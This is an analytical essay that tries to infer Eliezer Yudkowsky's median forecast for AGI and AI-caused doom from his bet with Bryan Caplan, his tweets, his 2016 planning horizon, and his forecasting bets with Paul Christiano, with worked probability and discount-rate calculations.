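The commenter's alternative would have committed Yudkowsky to much less, since someone with a median of 2100, or with no median at all, could also adopt it. If Ruth had a set of distributions with medians from 2031 to 2070, she could reject Cotra's argument and truthfully say that she didn't know whether 2050 was too early or too late. Yudkowsky did have an answer to that question, so even if he too had a set of distributions rather than a single one, they all seem to have favoured arrival before 2050.

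### The bet with Bryan Caplan

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks the fear of AI ending the world is fanciful, made a bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan had won all his previous public bets. He paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that humans don't control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth on that date. Yudkowsky wrote the terms, which Caplan (2017) published in full.

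Ordinary bets on extinction don't work, because the pessimist can't collect after winning. Caplan, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, explains that the optimist has to pay in advance, so that the pessimist can spend the money before the predicted extinction. If the world survives, the pessimist pays back more than they received.

Yudkowsky stood to gain or lose $100 on the bet, which looks like even odds. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, described the bet as 50–50 odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously". Cotra once took the bet to mean that Yudkowsky thought doom by 2030 was more than two-thirds likely, but later explained that she had misread the odds as two to one.

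Even odds would imply a 50% chance of doom only if Yudkowsky valued money in 2030 as much as money in 2017. Suppose he discounts future money by r a year, quite apart from any risk of doom. With a probability p of doom, his expected repayment is worth 200 × (1 − p) / (1 + r)¹³ dollars to him in 2017. The bet is worth taking if this is no more than $100, which means that p must be at least

1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2.

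| Yearly discount on future money | Lowest chance of doom by 2030 that justifies the bet | Median date of doom at that chance, if the yearly risk is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | Start of 2030 |
| 2% | 35% | 2037 |
| 3% | 27% | 2046 |
| 5% | 6% | About 2170 |
| 5.5% | 0% | None |

Caplan thought of it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. The odds would have been more informative in a shorter bet, because interest would have mattered less. Greg Colbourn later accepted the same terms over a shorter period, taking $250 from Caplan and agreeing to repay $500 in 2030. With six years to run and a 2% annual discount rate, for example, the threshold is 44% instead of 35%.

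Even the table is valid only if Yudkowsky had no cheaper way to get money before the end of the world. The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody will repay a mortgage after the world ends either. Suppose Yudkowsky had savings that earned 2% a year. If he had spent $100 of them in 2017 instead of taking Caplan's money, he would be about $129 poorer in 2030 if the world survived, rather than $200 poorer. If the world ended, neither loss would matter. The bet was therefore a bad deal for anyone with savings that earned less than 5.5%, *however* likely they thought doom was. Yudkowsky mentioned a retirement account with $6,000 in it during a September 2021 discussion with Christiano and Cotra, so he could probably have found $100 without the bet.

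Yudkowsky gave a different reason for betting. In a comment under Caplan's post, he explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the AI program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and the other against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Because Caplan kept winning his bets, Yudkowsky wanted him to bet on the world's survival, to exploit Caplan's good luck and his own bad luck. The terms required Caplan to announce this purpose. A person with that motive, serious or not, would take the bet at almost any probability of doom.

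Yudkowsky added that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", though he thought people might draw conclusions from the date. When he imagined what favour to ask of Caplan's luck, surviving until 2030 intuitively "seemed like the most I could reasonably ask". That remark is better evidence than the odds, because it suggests that he didn't take survival to 2030 for granted. Still, someone who gave doom a 25% chance might well ask the same favour.

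The bet is also about extinction, not AGI. If AGI arrived in 2028 but killed nobody until 2031, Yudkowsky would lose. His probability of doom by 2030 is therefore only a lower limit on his probability of AGI by then, and his median for AGI should be earlier than his median for doom, though he probably expects the gap to be small. One of Caplan's readers reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for $1,000 if someone creates unaligned superintelligence and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should have accepted only if he thought that outcome was less than 1% likely. He could have thought so because such an AI would be deadly or because nobody would ever build one, so we can't infer from this bet when he expected AGI.

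### A child living to see kindergarten

In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yudkowsky tweeted that he wanted to dampen the excitement. He guessed that scaling up ChatGPT would not produce AGI, and that AGI would take surprisingly long to arrive. He added that parents conceiving that day might have "a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten".

A child conceived that month would start kindergarten in about September 2028. The commenter took "a fair chance" to mean 50%, and so put Yudkowsky's median for AI killing everyone in late 2028. But this is the phrase that misled President Kennedy about the Bay of Pigs, where it stood for about 30%. If the yearly risk is constant, the different meanings imply very different medians:

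| Chance that the child lives to see kindergarten | Median date of doom |
|---|---|
| 30% | Early 2026 |
| 50% | September 2028 |
| 70% | Early 2034 |

Yudkowsky's "may have" makes the tweet even vaguer. It is good evidence that he took doom within six years seriously, even while he was telling other people to expect a longer wait, but we can't use it to estimate his median to within two years.

Other evidence is weaker. In March 2023 he wrote of people grieving that a daughter who had just lost her first tooth wouldn't get a chance to grow up, but he gave no probability. He has also bet on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030, at prices of up to 40%. He couldn't use the winnings if he were right, so these bets were a way of making a point. One person used his remarks and these bets to estimate his median as 2029, although a 40% chance by 2030 would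 put the median after 2030.

Yudkowsky addressed the question most directly in 2016, before any of these remarks, when he imagined someone ordering him at gunpoint to "infer your probability distribution from your own actions". He answered that he seemed to be planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years, or 2024 to 2056, but explained that this wasn't quite a forecast. He ignored the first 8 years partly because he could do little in so short a time, and he didn't plan beyond 40 because there would be time to make new plans. He was thus allowing for how useful his work could be over different periods, as an observer should when inferring someone's beliefs from their choice of job.

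The midpoint of that range is 2040, or about 2034 if we take the geometric mean of the shortest and longest waits. Neither figure is his median, since he didn't say how likely AGI was to arrive within the range. But someone with a firm median of 2030 would probably not have described his plans this way a few months before the bet with Caplan.

### His silence about short forecasts

The commenter's third piece of evidence was that Yudkowsky criticised long forecasts much more than short ones. This could be because he found the short ones more plausible or because he thought the long ones did more harm. In his December post, he compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who gives a 10% chance that it will sink within a week, while someone else is trying to get people into the lifeboats.

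If he thinks that harm is large, his criticism reveals less about his median. Suppose he considers each year by which a forecast is too late to be four times as bad as a year by which it is too early. By the formula for preparation dates, the best date to have people plan for is then his 20% quantile, and he would have a reason to attack any forecast later than that. His attacks on 2050 would show only that he gave AGI more than a 20% chance of arriving by then. (He also told Cotra that her timelines were too long, which is a statement about the date and needs no such correction.)

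Yudkowsky explained his silence about the title *AI 2027* in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He disliked the title because he thought the team was sacrificing its credibility "come 2027" for a short-term gain. He didn't complain because he expected that to have no effect, and he has been telling people for years to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs". Kokotajlo answered that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Yudkowsky called this "a possible error on my part". He evidently doubted that AI would arrive in 2027 but didn't say so, so his public silence about short forecasts is poor evidence that he shared them.

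The commenter also argued that Yudkowsky's contempt for people who predicted AGI in 2050 would be very unfair if it arrived after 2037, so he must be confident that it will come sooner. This doesn't follow, because he objects mainly to how they reached the date, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion. But he also calls shorter timelines "the correct directions" and says that his 2021 essay looks clearly correct in retrospect. AGI had not arrived when he wrote this, so he must have been very confident that it would come well before 2050. That was his view in December 2025, after three years of rapid progress, and we can't infer from it what his median was in 2020, when Cotra wrote her report.

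### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky has sometimes given probabilities for events that come before AGI. In November 2021 he and Paul Christiano discussed whether AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Someone told Yudkowsky that Metaculus gave this about an 8% chance. He doubled the number and said his own probability was "at least 16%", though he would have to look into it before saying how much higher.

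Christiano studied past problems and the scores needed for medals, and settled on an 8% chance that AI would win gold. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms. They staked their credit as forecasters rather than money, and Christiano measured that credit in bits. A forecaster gains one bit by giving the actual outcome twice the probability that the other gave it. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. If it didn't, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

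In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both reported that their AI systems had performed at gold-medal level. There was some doubt about whether this met the terms. Christiano had noted in a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that Yudkowsky once spoke of AI having the ability by the end of 2025, whereas the later terms required a system built before that year's contest. The market still resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

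"At least 16%" is a lower bound on one point of a distribution. It is consistent with believing that gold by 2025 was 20% likely or 90% likely, so it doesn't determine a median even for the Olympiad. The vagueness also limited what Yudkowsky could win or lose. Christiano invited him to name a higher number, and when he didn't, treated his forecast as exactly 16%. If Yudkowsky had said 50%, he would have gained 2.6 bits instead of 1, but he would have lost 0.9 bits if AI had not won gold.

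We can infer little about Yudkowsky's timeline for AGI from his success, because we don't know how closely he thought a gold medal and AGI were connected. Christiano, by contrast, said a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

Yudkowsky came closer to revealing a timeline two months earlier, in the discussion with Christiano and Cotra. Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to agree on a bet because each thought that current trends fitted his own view. One candidate was whether a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before AI transformed the economy. Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure that a machine proof before the end of the world was more than 50% likely. He then guessed 65% if timelines were relatively long and 40% if the world ended within about five years.

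Together these numbers imply a probability for the short timeline. If w is his probability that the end would come within five years, his overall probability of a proof should be

0.40w + 0.65(1 − w) = 0.65 − 0.25w.

| Overall probability of a machine proof before the end | Implied chance of the end by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 55% | 40% |
| 60% | 20% |

Taken literally, the 50% figure would put his median for the end of the world before September 2026. But changing his overall estimate by five points changes the result by twenty points, and he was guessing at all three numbers. The calculation also leaves out any timeline between "five years" and "relatively long". He almost certainly didn't mean that the world would probably end by 2026, so attributing that forecast to him would be a mistake.

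In the same discussion, Yudkowsky suggested a looser test. He thought a machine proof that came before AI had greatly sped up economic growth would fit his picture of AI better than Christiano's. He could say this without naming a year for either event.

### Which median fits the record

Yudkowsky's conduct best fits a median "well before 2050". He used that phrase about his own behaviour, and it agrees with what he told Cotra, the middle of his 2016 planning range and his remarks after ChatGPT. He gave more than a direction, since he wrote "well before" and was confident in 2025 that shorter timelines had already proved correct. The commenter was right that he had said more than "I don't know".

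A median of 2028 to 2030 is possible, especially for the months after ChatGPT's release, but it depends on reading a joking bet as even odds and "a fair chance" as exactly 50%. A median in the mid-2030s fits the same remarks about as well. The commenter argued for accepting the earlier dates anyway, because we shouldn't reward people for making joking predictions instead of writing hundred-page reports. Another reader objected that believing someone made a prediction is neither a reward nor a punishment. That seems right, since what Yudkowsky believed doesn't depend on how much effort he put into explaining it.

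Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk when Cotra wrote her report, made a fairer complaint in the same thread, that Yudkowsky's statements implied short timelines but "tended to be vague and hard to interpret". In 2021 Karnofsky himself forecast a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, and could sympathise with anyone who said 25% or 75%. He now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031. Readers can see how far his forecast has moved, but they can't make that comparison for Yudkowsky. A critic who assigns Yudkowsky a median of 2029 will credit him with a precise forecast he never made if AGI arrives in 2031. If it arrives in 2042, the same critic will blame him for missing by thirteen years, even though "well before 2050" was nearly right.
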